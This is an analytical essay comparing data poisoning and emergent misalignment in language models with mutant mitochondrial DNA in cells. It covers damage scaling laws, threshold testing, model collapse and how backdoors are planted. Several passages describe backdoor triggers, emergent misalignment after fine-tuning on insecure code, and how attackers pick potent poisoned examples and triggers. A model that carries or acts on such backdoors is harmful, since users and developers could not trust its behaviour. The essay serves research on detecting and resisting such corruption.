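In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They inserted extra chat-style sequences in which the user's message contained a trigger and the answer was either random characters or French. The damage is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text over a matching clean model, so a rise from 20 to 21 counts as 0.05. With the corrupted share written as *ε*, it approximately followed

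damage = *C* × *ε*^*a*,

where *C* and *a* are constants for a given model and training time. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than most backdoor studies, and they leave open whether the law holds at very small ones.

The exponent *a* sets the shape of the curve, and when it is 1, damage is proportional to the share of corrupted tokens. It started near 1 in both the smaller and larger models, then fell during training in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones. Part of the damage should be proportional whatever the corrupted text contains, because a model with 10 per cent corrupted tokens has trained on 10 per cent less clean text than its clean counterpart.

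### Why a square law would be normal

Halder and colleagues proved that under fairly ordinary conditions, a small amount of contamination does damage proportional to the square of its share. A model with a single adjustable number *x* shows why. Suppose that its error on clean data is *x*²/2, which is lowest at *x* = 0, and that its error on corrupted data is (*x* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at *x* = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

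(1 − *ε*)*x*²/2 + *ε*(*x* − 1)²/2,

and the lowest point is at *x* = *ε*. The error on clean data is then *ε*²/2. Doubling the corrupted share moves the model twice as far from its best setting and does four times the damage. The first small movement costs very little because the error curve is level at its lowest point.

The theorem extends this to any number of parameters, provided the error functions are smooth and the error rises in every direction from the clean optimum. Under those conditions the exponent must be a whole number, generally 2, so a fractional exponent must have some other cause.

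If damage grows with the square of the corrupted share, there is no threshold, because doubling the share quadruples the damage from any starting point. Small shares could easily be mistaken for a silent range, though, since a tenth of the corruption does only a hundredth of the damage.

### Two fractional exponents

Halder and colleagues looked for a cause of fractional exponents by analysing a form of linear regression in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The probability that a clean example's size exceeds *t* is *t*^−*q*, so extreme examples are more common when *q* is low. The method caps each example's influence at a level *τ*. A high cap preserves more of the information in extreme clean examples but also gives each corrupted example more influence. The fractional exponent arises because the best cap depends on the corrupted share.

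If there are only a few examples per parameter, the damage, leaving out constants, is

*τ*^−*q* + *ετ*².

With *q* = 4, the two terms are equal when *τ*⁶ = 1/*ε*, and each is then *ε*^(2/3). The general exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2). If there are a great many examples per parameter, the damage is instead

(*τ*^−(*q*−1) + *ετ*)².

With *q* = 4, the terms in the bracket are equal when *τ*⁴ = 1/*ε*, and the damage is proportional to *ε*^(3/2). For general *q*, the exponent is 2 − 2/*q*. The table gives the damage as a percentage of the damage at a reference share.

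| Corrupted share, relative to the reference | *a* = 2/3 | *a* = 3/2 | *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| One quarter | 40% | 13% | 6% |
| One half | 63% | 35% | 25% |
| The full reference share | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With an exponent below 1, the first corrupted examples each do more harm than later ones, which is the opposite of a threshold. If *a* = 2/3, a developer who removed half the corrupted data would undo only 37 per cent of the damage, and would have to remove nearly all of it to restore the model's quality. In a cell with a threshold, by contrast, a slight reduction in the mutant share can restore function.

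The two exponents differ because clean data compensates for corruption better when examples are plentiful. Each parameter then has many clean examples to dilute the corrupted ones, which resembles complementation in a cell. When examples are scarce, a single corrupted one can dominate the parameter it affects, so a few parameters are badly wrong and the rest are untouched.

Simulations of the regression matched both exponents, 2/3 and 3/2, but neither was measured in a language model. Halder and colleagues suggest that in language models, limited training time acts like the cap, because a model learns some patterns quickly and others hardly at all before training ends. If so, the exponent in larger models should approach a value between 1 and 2. They present this explanation as a hypothesis, supported by measurements on one model with 168 million parameters.

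### A cut-off in the scoring

Perplexity has no equivalent of a cell's spare capacity, so any loss of quality raises it. A company whose product needs text of a certain quality could still face a threshold, at the share of corrupted data where quality falls below that level. That threshold would come from the company's needs rather than from how the model learns.

Pass-or-fail scoring imposes a similar minimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how the probability that a score exceeds a cut-off can change sharply even though the scores shift smoothly. Studies of emergent misalignment often use such cut-offs. Rao and colleagues, for instance, had a language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

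Suppose the average alignment score falls linearly from 90 with no bad data to 10 with only bad data, and individual answers vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10. If we ignore coherence, the same answers give these results.

| Bad data | Average score | Misaligned, cut-off at 30 | Misaligned, cut-off at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 70 | 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 50 | 2% | 50% |
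| 75% | 30 | 50% | 98% |
| 100% | 10 | 98% | 100% |

A reader could mistake either of the last two columns for a threshold. Moving the cut-off by 20 points changes the percentage of bad data at which the apparent threshold falls by 25 percentage points.

Real scores are sensitive to such choices too. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers in several ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on which model judged the answers and whether a score exactly at the cut-off counted. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data expressing unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers then counted as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent at some share of bad data is therefore weak evidence of an onset unless a model trained on comparable good data has a clearly lower rate.

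Averaging over different questions can also create a step. If a model gets worse on some questions while improving on others, the average may stay level until one of the trends stops.

Pass-or-fail scoring does not explain every jump, however. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden appearance of new abilities in larger language models was an artefact of such scoring. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is true in some cases, but researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal activity. The step in Gu and colleagues' biography experiment also appeared in validation loss, so pass-or-fail scoring cannot explain it.

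*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two sets of multiple-choice questions during pretraining, and found that they began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The same tipping point appeared in the probability of the correct answer, which is a continuous measure. Corrupted data that raised a model's loss smoothly might therefore push it back across such a point and suddenly remove an ability. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a power law for overall quality does not rule out thresholds for particular abilities.

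### Too few shares

Researchers who test chemicals on living organisms often report the lowest tested dose with a statistically significant effect. *Historical control data for the interpretation of ecotoxicity data* points out that this figure depends on the spacing between the doses. The onsets that Wang and colleagues found, at 25 per cent bad health advice and 75 per cent insecure code, are likewise the lowest tested proportions that showed an effect, so they depend on the spacing between the proportions tested.

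Suppose the true rate of misaligned answers is 40 per cent times the square of the share of training data that is bad, and a team can detect any rate above 1 per cent. The rate passes 1 per cent when about 16 per cent of the data is bad. A team that tests shares of 5, 25 and 75 per cent will report an onset at 25 per cent, while a team that tests 10, 50 and 90 per cent will report one at 50 per cent. This curve has no threshold, and neither team could infer much about its shape from the onset it reported.

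A score of zero can be misleading in the same way. If a model gives misaligned answers 1 per cent of the time, a sample of 300 answers still has about a 5 per cent chance of containing none. *Molecular Signaling Network Motifs Provide a Mechanistic Basis for Cellular Threshold Responses* makes this point about toxic chemicals, where a dose may appear harmless only because the sample was small. Government agencies therefore assume by default that there is no safe dose and extrapolate in a straight line from higher doses.

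### A sudden change during training

A model can also change abruptly while the corrupted share stays the same. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) that trained only a tiny set of added parameters, called an adapter, and left the rest of the model fixed. Turner and colleagues found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, and signs of it inside the adapter.

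Rao and colleagues looked for the same signs in Qwen2.5-14B. At each training step, they compared the adapter's values five steps earlier and five steps later to see whether it had changed direction. This measure spiked around step 200 of the first round of training on risky financial advice, but the spike did not coincide with a change in misalignment or recur in later rounds. Misalignment did rise quickly in their experiment, so the result casts doubt only on whether a reproducible internal switch accompanies the rise.

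*Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment*, by Arnold and Lörch (2025), separates misalignment from other changes in behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, changes in alignment made up only about 3 per cent of the total change during fine-tuning, and alignment deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A researcher who measured only alignment would miss most of what had changed before the apparent onset of misalignment.

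Schreiber and Goldstein found a similar delay in DeepSeek-V3.1. In one run, the gap in alignment between the versions trained on insecure and secure code stayed near zero until step 8 of about 40 and then widened sharply. Alignment was measured as an average score from 0 to 10, so a pass-or-fail cut-off did not cause the change. The share of corrupted data did not cause it either, because every code example used to train the insecure-code version was insecure.

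The timing of misalignment varied with the random seed and the training data. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with another. On average, models trained on reckless medical advice showed misalignment after learning about 39 per cent of the task, compared with 93 per cent for models trained on code.

Such a delay can look like a threshold in the share of insecure examples. Each step used 128 examples, so DeepSeek had trained on about 1,000 insecure examples by step 8. If misalignment begins after about that many and clean examples make no difference, a model trained on 5,400 examples will become misaligned only if more than 19 per cent of them are insecure. For Qwen3-235B, the same calculation gives 57 per cent with the first seed and 28 per cent with the second.

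### How to test for a threshold

A convincing test would vary the share of corrupted data in small steps, train several models at each share, and measure quality on a continuous scale. It would then check whether a curve with a threshold fits the results better than a smooth one.

Researchers could start with a few widely spaced shares to find the region where the effect changes. *EthoCRED*, a framework for judging studies of how chemicals affect animal behaviour, gives a typical factor of 3.2 between doses. At that spacing, seven shares would cover 0.1 to 100 per cent. Researchers could then test perhaps ten closely spaced shares around any apparent bend.

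Using several seeds matters because individual runs can jump while the average changes gradually. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When the questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most runs scored close to zero because the models did not answer in the right format. At 10 per cent, the runs split into one group near zero and another that did at least as well as guessing. Above 20 per cent, all runs did about as well as guessing or better.

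With a single run per share, whether the jump seemed to come before or after 10 per cent would depend on chance. The split also appeared in a continuous measure of error, so it was not an artefact of scoring. Individual models differed sharply, but a larger share of questions mainly changed how many succeeded. A test for a threshold should therefore report individual runs as well as their average.

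For a fixed number of runs, testing more shares leaves fewer runs at each share. *Comparing statistical analyses to estimate thresholds in ecotoxicology* compared two designs for a toxicity test with 18 samples, three of them unexposed. One design used five doses with three samples each, and the other used fifteen doses with one sample each. For language models, a wide search with one run per share, followed by about five runs at each share near the bend, would combine the advantages of both designs.

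For a continuous measure, researchers can use the average judge score, or the probability a model gives to a fixed harmful answer compared with a harmless one. They also have to decide whether to compare only the shares they tested or to fit a curve through them. Kappenberg, Duda and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance for statistical design and analysis of toxicological dose–response experiments*, note that recent research favours fitting curves for various kinds of toxicity test. A simple alternative to the power law is a curve that stays at zero up to a share *t* and then rises in a straight line:

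damage = *b* × (*ε* − *t*) for *ε* > *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Both curves have two adjustable constants, so neither fits better just because it is more flexible. The fairest way to compare them is to fit each curve to the results at some shares and see how well it predicts the results at the others. The curves differ most at low shares, where the effect is smallest, so those shares need the most test answers.

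Even a good fit would not show that the bend depends on the share itself. The team would have to repeat the test with different amounts of training and data set sizes, and see whether the bend stayed at the same share. Gu and colleagues' biography experiment came closest to this whole design, with closely spaced shares, repeated runs and checks on both training time and the number of biographies.

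The ecotoxicology comparison used 36,000 simulated data sets, some with a threshold and some without, so the right answer was known in every case. As a further precaution, a team studying corrupted data could test its planned analysis on simulated data before training any models, to learn how often it would find a threshold in a smooth curve.

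## Random copying and segregation in cells, and what replaces them in training

A cell's share of mutant mtDNA changes throughout life because the cell continually replaces copies and divides them between daughter cells, largely at random. Cells that all start with 30 per cent mutant copies can therefore end up with anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. The examples in a training set do not multiply or die out in this way, which is probably the most serious flaw in the comparison. Some copying does occur when developers repeat data or train models on the output of earlier models.

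### How chance changes the mutant share

A cell copies its nuclear DNA once before each division and gives each daughter a complete set. It can copy mtDNA at any time, even if it never divides again. Suppose a cell has ten copies, three of them mutant. It breaks down one copy at random and then duplicates one of the remaining nine. The number of mutant copies rises to four if the cell breaks down a normal copy and duplicates a mutant one, with probability 0.7 × 3/9, or 23 per cent. It falls to two with probability 0.3 × 7/9, also 23 per cent. Because the mutant share is as likely to rise as to fall, its average over many cells stays the same while the shares in individual cells increasingly differ.

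Cell division adds to the variation. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* models a cell that doubles its mitochondria and gives a random half to each daughter. If the cell with three mutant copies in ten doubled all its mtDNA, one daughter might get five of the six mutant copies and the other only one, giving them mutant shares of 50 and 10 per cent. Each daughter would then start its next division from its new share.

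Biologists call this process genetic drift. Johnston (2019), in *Varied Mechanisms and Models for the Varying Mitochondrial Bottleneck*, describes it with a formula that the geneticist Sewall Wright derived for gene variants in a population:

*V* = *p*(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*t*].

*V* is the variance of the mutant share across cell lineages, and *p* is the share they all started with. *N* is the number of segregating units, meaning the copies drawn at random in each generation, and *t* is the number of generations.

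The formula follows from what happens in one generation. If *N* copies are drawn at random from a cell with mutant share *h*, the new share has an average of *h* and a variance of *h*(1 − *h*)/*N*. *h*(1 − *h*) measures how mixed a cell is, and each draw reduces its average by a factor of 1 − 1/*N*. After *t* draws, that average is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 1/*N*)^*t*. *V* is the total drop from the starting value *p*(1 − *p*), because the mixture lost within cells becomes variance between them.

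For *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 10, the standard deviation of the mutant share is about 0.37 with *N* = 10 and 0.05 with *N* = 1,000. If a cell fails at a mutant share of 60 per cent, roughly a quarter of the lineages with *N* = 10 have reached that level by *t* = 10. With *N* = 1,000, practically none have, because 60 per cent is more than six standard deviations above the average.

Drift continues until a lineage has only one kind of mtDNA, after which only a new mutation can make it mixed again. Without selection, the average mutant share stays at 30 per cent, so 30 per cent of lineages must end up fully mutant. By the end, nearly a third of the cells would have failed, but a test on the whole tissue would still give 30 per cent, so a low average share does not rule out sudden failures in individual cells.

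### The bottleneck in egg cells

Drift is especially strong between a mother and her children. A mature egg has more than 100,000 copies of mtDNA, but the cells that give rise to eggs have far fewer. Chinnery and colleagues estimate that the number falls to about 200 in mice and 500 in humans. With so few copies, random sampling can give the same mother's eggs very different shares of mutant mtDNA.

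Researchers often express the resulting variation as a bottleneck size, the value of *N* that would produce it in one draw. If a mother's share is 50 per cent and her eggs have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the bottleneck size is 0.25/0.04, or about 6. Johnston warns that the number of copies may never have been that low, because the figure combines the effects of many divisions and rounds of replacement. According to the formula, about 87 generations with 500 copies would produce the same variation as one draw of about 6.

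It is also unclear what the segregating units are. Burr and Chinnery describe three possibilities. Each copy may segregate independently, the cell may replicate only some of its copies, or several may travel together in a cluster. In the last two cases, *N* is smaller than the number of copies.

The bottleneck is beneficial because it makes the share of mutant mtDNA vary between mother and child. If every child inherited exactly its mother's share, new mutations would accumulate in every line of descent until the lines died out. *Avoiding misleading estimates using mtDNA heteroplasmy statistics* explains that this variation lets some offspring inherit less of the mutation than their mother had.

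Other offspring inherit more mutant mtDNA than their mother. In an m.8993T>G family described in OMIM, a mother with 78 per cent mutant mtDNA had four affected children, all above 95 per cent. If drift had gone as far as it can, each child would have had a 78 per cent chance of being fully mutant, and the chance of all four being fully mutant would have been 37 per cent. Actual drift is weaker, so such families should be rarer. But doctors tend to publish families with several sick children, so this case alone is not evidence that the mutation has an advantage.

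### Clonal expansion with age

A new mutation starts as a single copy among hundreds or thousands. If it is neutral, its chance of taking over the cell equals its starting share, so in a cell with 750 copies that chance is 1 in 750. Most new mutations disappear, but so many arise over a lifetime that some take over. Biologists call this process clonal expansion.

In *Mitochondrial DNA mosaicism in normal human somatic cells*, An, Nam and colleagues (2024) sequenced 2,096 colonies from 31 people, each colony grown from one healthy cell. One donor had inherited a variant in a non-coding region of mtDNA. The variant averaged 32 per cent across 39 colonies, but 11 of them carried almost only the variant, 25 carried almost none of it, and three were in between. This donor's cells had therefore nearly reached the end state of the formula, in which 32 per cent of cells would be fully mutant.

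The variation grew with age and was much weaker in cells from a 19-week-old fetus. From the variation at different ages, An and colleagues estimated that a dividing cell replaces all its mtDNA 14 to 21 times a year. In their simulation of cells with 750 copies, an inherited share of 10 per cent rose to 100 per cent in about a tenth of the cells after 1,440 such replacements, which would take roughly 70 to 100 years.

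This can happen without cell division. In *High-throughput single-cell analysis reveals progressive mitochondrial DNA mosaicism throughout life* (2023), Glynos, Bozhilova and colleagues measured about 4,500 single cells from mice with one of two harmful transfer RNA mutations. For one mutation, the share of cells with only one kind of mtDNA rose from 0.4 per cent at birth to 9 per cent at one year. In some animals, the tissue average was below the biochemical threshold while many individual cells were above it.

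Because cells in the spleen divide often and most brain cells do not, the team's model predicted more than six times as much variation in the spleen as in the brain at one year. But the two organs were equally variable. Brain cells may therefore replace their mtDNA faster than biologists had assumed. Glynos and colleagues suggest that slowing this replacement could delay disease, but nobody has yet tested this properly.

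Drift cannot explain every expansion. In *Selfish mutations promote age-associated erosion of mtDNA integrity in mammals*, Korotkevich, Conrad and colleagues (2025) found many mutations in liver cells from two-year-old mice at shares far higher than drift could produce. These cells have about 10,000 copies of mtDNA and replace them only about 40 times in two years. According to the formula, drift would then produce only 0.4 per cent of the maximum variance. This is compatible with An and colleagues' results, because their human cells had far fewer copies and decades more time for drift.

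### Selection

Some mutations spread faster because they help the mtDNA molecule carrying them to multiply. Korotkevich and colleagues found such "driver" mutations in the region that controls mtDNA replication. A driver also carries along any other mutation on the same molecule, including harmful ones. The disease mutation m.3243A>G behaved like a driver in human liver cells. Large deletions may spread for another reason, which *Mitochondrial DNA mutations in ageing and cancer* calls "survival of the smallest". A shorter molecule may take less time to copy, an advantage that a single-letter change cannot give.

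Even a tiny difference in how fast its copies multiply changes a mutation's chance of taking over a cell. By a standard formula of population genetics, a mutation that starts at 30 per cent in a cell with *N* = 1,000 has a 52 per cent chance of taking over if its copies multiply 0.1 per cent faster per generation, and a 13 per cent chance if they multiply 0.1 per cent more slowly.

Selection can also act on whole cells. In *Single-cell analysis reveals context-dependent, cell-level selection of mtDNA* (2024), Kotrys, Durham and colleagues edited the mtDNA of cultured human cells, giving some a mutation that altered a protein in complex I and others a silent change two letters away. After five days on glucose, the average share of the harmful mutation had fallen from 66 to 57 per cent. On galactose, which forces cells to rely on their mitochondria, it fell to 38 per cent. The silent change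 stayed at about 70 per cent on both sugars.

Individual cell lineages, however, kept a stable share of the harmful mutation. The average fell because cells with a high share multiplied more slowly. The direction of selection depended on the surroundings. Where losing complex I is an advantage, cells with many mutant copies took over.

Selection against harmful mutations is also visible in the body. In An and colleagues' colonies, no mutation that cut a protein short exceeded 90 per cent, although other mutations did. *T cell differentiation drives the negative selection of pathogenic mitochondrial DNA variants* reports that mature memory T cells carry less m.3243A>G than naive ones, so the same mutation seems to become more common in the liver and less common in the blood. Selection also acts between generations. *Trans-generational maintenance of mitochondrial DNA integrity in oocytes during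 early folliculogenesis* cites evidence from mice, flies, worms and human mothers and children that harmful mutations become rarer from one generation to the next.

Burr and Chinnery describe mice that carried a severe mutation in one gene and a milder one in another. The severe mutation disappeared within four generations, but the milder one persisted. Glynos and colleagues, however, could explain most of the variation in their mice by drift alone. The 30 per cent rule is therefore a baseline for neutral mutations, and the real odds depend on the mutation, the tissue and the conditions.

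### A corrupted example in training

Suppose that 30 per cent of a training set is corrupted. The training program shuffles the data and divides it into mini-batches of 32 examples. Training on an example neither removes it from the data set nor duplicates it. If there is a second pass, the program reshuffles the same examples and uses each of them once more. Shuffling changes only their order, so the corrupted share is still 30 per cent at the end.

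The corrupted share does vary between batches. With 32 examples per batch, its standard deviation is 8 percentage points, the same as in a cell that draws 32 copies. But the next batch comes from the original data set, whereas a cell's next generation comes from the copies it has just drawn. The table compares the two cases, both starting with a corrupted share of 30 per cent.

| Draws | Variation if each draw comes from the previous one | Variation in the average of all batches so far |
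|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 24 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 45 points | 0.8 points |

Random variation in a cell lineage's mutant fraction compounds with each draw, and after 100 draws most lineages are entirely mutant or entirely normal, whereas variation in the corrupted fraction of the data a model has seen averages out during training. After a full pass that variation is zero, because the model has trained on every example once.

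The parameters do carry over from each training step to the next, so an unusually corrupted batch affects the steps that follow. The order of the data can therefore matter, as it did when Souly and colleagues packed poisoned examples densely into batches or placed them all at the end. But each new batch also pulls the parameters back towards values that suit the data set as a whole, whereas a cell's mutant share has no fixed reference to pull it back.

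Training runs that use the same data but different random seeds are the closest equivalent to sister cells. Such runs can differ as sharply as cells do, as Pallakonda and colleagues showed with backdoors and Zhao and colleagues showed with multiple-choice runs.

Differences between training runs must have another cause, though. Sister cells can behave differently because their mutant shares differ, so a researcher can predict which will fail by sequencing their mtDNA. The training runs all had the same corrupted share, so inspecting the data could not show which would go wrong. A tissue with a few failed cells still has the others, but a developer usually releases only one model and has no others to compensate if that run goes badly.

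### Repeated data

Some examples do have copies in the training set. The same text may appear on many websites, or developers may include a trusted source several times. If a source makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and the developer includes it ten times, its share rises to about 1 per cent. The share of any corrupted example in that source also rises about tenfold. Repeating a favoured source resembles a driver mutation in that its errors get copied along with it.

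By contrast, running through the whole data set twice doubles the number of times the model trains on each corrupted example but leaves the corrupted share unchanged, as when a cell doubles all its mtDNA.

Repeating training text can harm a model even when the text is uncorrupted. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times, so that it made up about a tenth of the training text. A model with 800 million parameters performed as well as one half its size. The damage was worst at intermediate amounts of repetition, probably because memorising the repeated text used up capacity needed for general patterns.

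Repetition can also determine whether a model learns something at all. Gu and colleagues showed this in a more recent experiment by filling the same share of the data with fewer biographies, each repeated more often.

Websites or developers make the copies before training starts, and the finished data set stays fixed, so none of this is drift in the biological sense. Variation would compound only if each training set were a random sample of the previous one.

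### Models trained on other models' output

Roughly the same thing happens when developers train each model on text from the previous one. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues described how such a chain deteriorates. According to the summary of the early work in *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026), rare content disappears first and quality declines afterwards.

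Several researchers have recognised this as genetic drift. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) compared a word's frequency in successive training sets to that of a gene variant in successive generations. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that the match is exact for a model that only counts how often each word occurs. If each new model learns entirely from *M* words generated by the last, the frequency of any word follows Wright's process with *N* = *M*. A word's expected frequency stays the same, but a word that is missing from one sample never returns.

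The probability that a word with frequency *p* is missing from a sample of *M* words is (1 − *p*)^*M*. Riis ran a similar simulation on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it and produces 120,000 tokens per generation. In a sample of that size, a word that occurs once in 100,000 has a 30 per cent chance of being missing, while one that occurs once in 10,000 is almost certain to appear. In the simulation, unusual combinations of words disappeared, and the text became more generic.

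Common content drifts very slowly when samples are large. If 30 per cent of documents contain a false claim and each model generates a million documents for the next, ten generations of drift give that share a standard deviation of only about 0.14 percentage points. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise found that forgetting takes a long time for simple distributions with many samples.

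Neural networks do not follow the formula exactly. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that two small sequence-generating networks gave some probability to items missing from their training data, and so lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator overproduced its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. When each generation was trained on handwritten digits generated by the one before, the number of kinds of digit fell from 30 to one within 15 generations.

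The formula also assumes that each generation's random errors are independent. *Break Step* (2026) tested the opposite case by reusing the same random draws in every generation. Seven of eight language models lost diversity quickly, but all seven kept it when each generation used fresh draws. Independent errors partly cancel, so after 100 generations their total is typically about ten times a single error, while 100 identical errors add up to 100 times a single error. Even with fresh draws, three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations.

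### What real data prevents

Mixing real data back in counteracts drift because it can restore what earlier generations lost. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) compared several training mixtures in a simple statistical model. Training on the output of several recent models instead of only the last one delayed total collapse but did not prevent it. When each generation trained on a pool of real data and the output of all earlier models, quality fell a little and then levelled off.

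In Gilestro's version of the theory, real data has the same role as immigrants in a small population. Diversity here means the probability that two randomly chosen items differ. If each generation trains on *m* real samples and a much larger number of generated ones, diversity settles at about

2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

of its level in the real data. One real sample per generation preserves two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95 per cent, however many generated samples there are. The curve is smooth, so any minimum amount of real data reflects a choice about how much diversity to keep. With the handwritten digits, about 10 per cent real data was enough to preserve all 30 kinds.

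Rare items need far more real samples. A generation needs 10,000 of them to have a 63 per cent chance of including something that occurs once in 10,000. The samples also have to cover the right subject. When Gilestro used a fixed amount of real data on one topic out of ten, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7 per cent when the same amount covered all ten.

Gilestro considers this the same rule that allows 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models of different sizes. Both results depend on a count, but apparently for different reasons. Souly and colleagues trained each model once, so there were no generations over which anything could drift. The immigration rule also requires only about one copy of an item to arrive per generation, whereas 100 poisoned documents were too few to plant a backdoor.

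Drift by itself is more likely to remove rare corruption than to spread it. If nothing favours a false claim found in one document in a million, it has a one-in-a-million chance of eventually taking over. Adding clean real data makes removal more likely. If a tenth of each generation's data is fresh and clean, and each model reproduces the frequencies it learned, a corrupted share of 30 per cent falls to about 10 per cent after ten generations and 3 per cent after 22. But if 1 per cent of the fresh data is corrupted, the share settles at 1 per cent instead of zero.

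A backdoor should be especially hard to pass on, because a model shows the behaviour only when a prompt contains the trigger, and prompts used to generate training data rarely contain it. This is an inference, and subliminal learning may be an exception, as when a model learned German from number lists.

Selection can override all these odds, as it does in cells. People and automated filters select which generated text gets published, and Riis showed that the outcome depends on what they select for. Filtering for correctness or quality can preserve structure that drift would erase, but favouring whatever is already common cannot. A false claim that readers like to share could therefore spread even though drift alone would probably eliminate it.

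Training can also go wrong for reasons other than random sampling. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) identifies four sources of error in image-generating models that train on a mixture of fresh and generated data. One of them, truncation error, can by itself move the models progressively away from the real data.

### Attackers choose their examples

Copying errors in mtDNA arise regardless of their effects, although selection may later favour some of them, as with driver mutations. By contrast, an attacker can choose what corrupted examples contain, how many there are and sometimes where they fall in the training data.

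An attacker can choose a trigger that appears in no clean example, and can also test many candidate examples on an open model and keep the most effective. Paulo and colleagues found that bad examples differ greatly in their influence, so a set of only the strongest could presumably do the same damage with a smaller share of the training data.

Measurements with randomly chosen bad examples are therefore a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Even if a model tolerates ordinary errors in 5 per cent of its training data, an attacker could succeed by corrupting far less. A published threshold would help the attacker decide how many examples to plant. Biologists can reasonably estimate a threshold from past patients because mutations cannot adapt to a doctor's test in this way. Attackers can adapt, so an estimate based on past attacks may not hold for the next one.

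### No separate working copies

Each copy of mtDNA in a cell remains a separate molecule that makes its own RNA. Researchers can count the mutant copies, and if the cell loses one, the others are unchanged. A trained network has no such units, because each example contributes to adjustments of the same parameters, and later examples adjust them again. There is no general way to work out from the finished model what share of its training data was corrupted.

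Before biologists understood genes, many held a similar view of heredity, that a child was a blend of its parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would halve a rare useful trait in each generation until it disappeared. Parents pass genes on intact, so this dilution does not occur. Gilestro points out that it does occur when developers combine several models by averaging their parameters, since a change that only one of *N* models has learned shrinks to 1/*N* of its size.

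Averaging can also be worse than diluting. Gilestro trained pairs of small image classifiers to label some classes of image differently, then averaged each pair. The accuracy of the averaged network fell from 97 to 3 per cent as the share of classes with conflicting labels rose, although both original networks worked well by their own labels. A cell with equal numbers of normal and mutant copies often works normally, but the averaged network did not fully retain either set of labels.

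Ordinary training on a mixture of clean and corrupted data is less destructive, because the program adjusts all the parameters together to suit both. The model can learn two separate behaviours when something in the input, such as a trigger, distinguishes them, but it does not store them as separate copies that a developer could count or remove. A developer who discovers corrupted examples after training can delete them from the data set, but the model does not change until someone retrains it.
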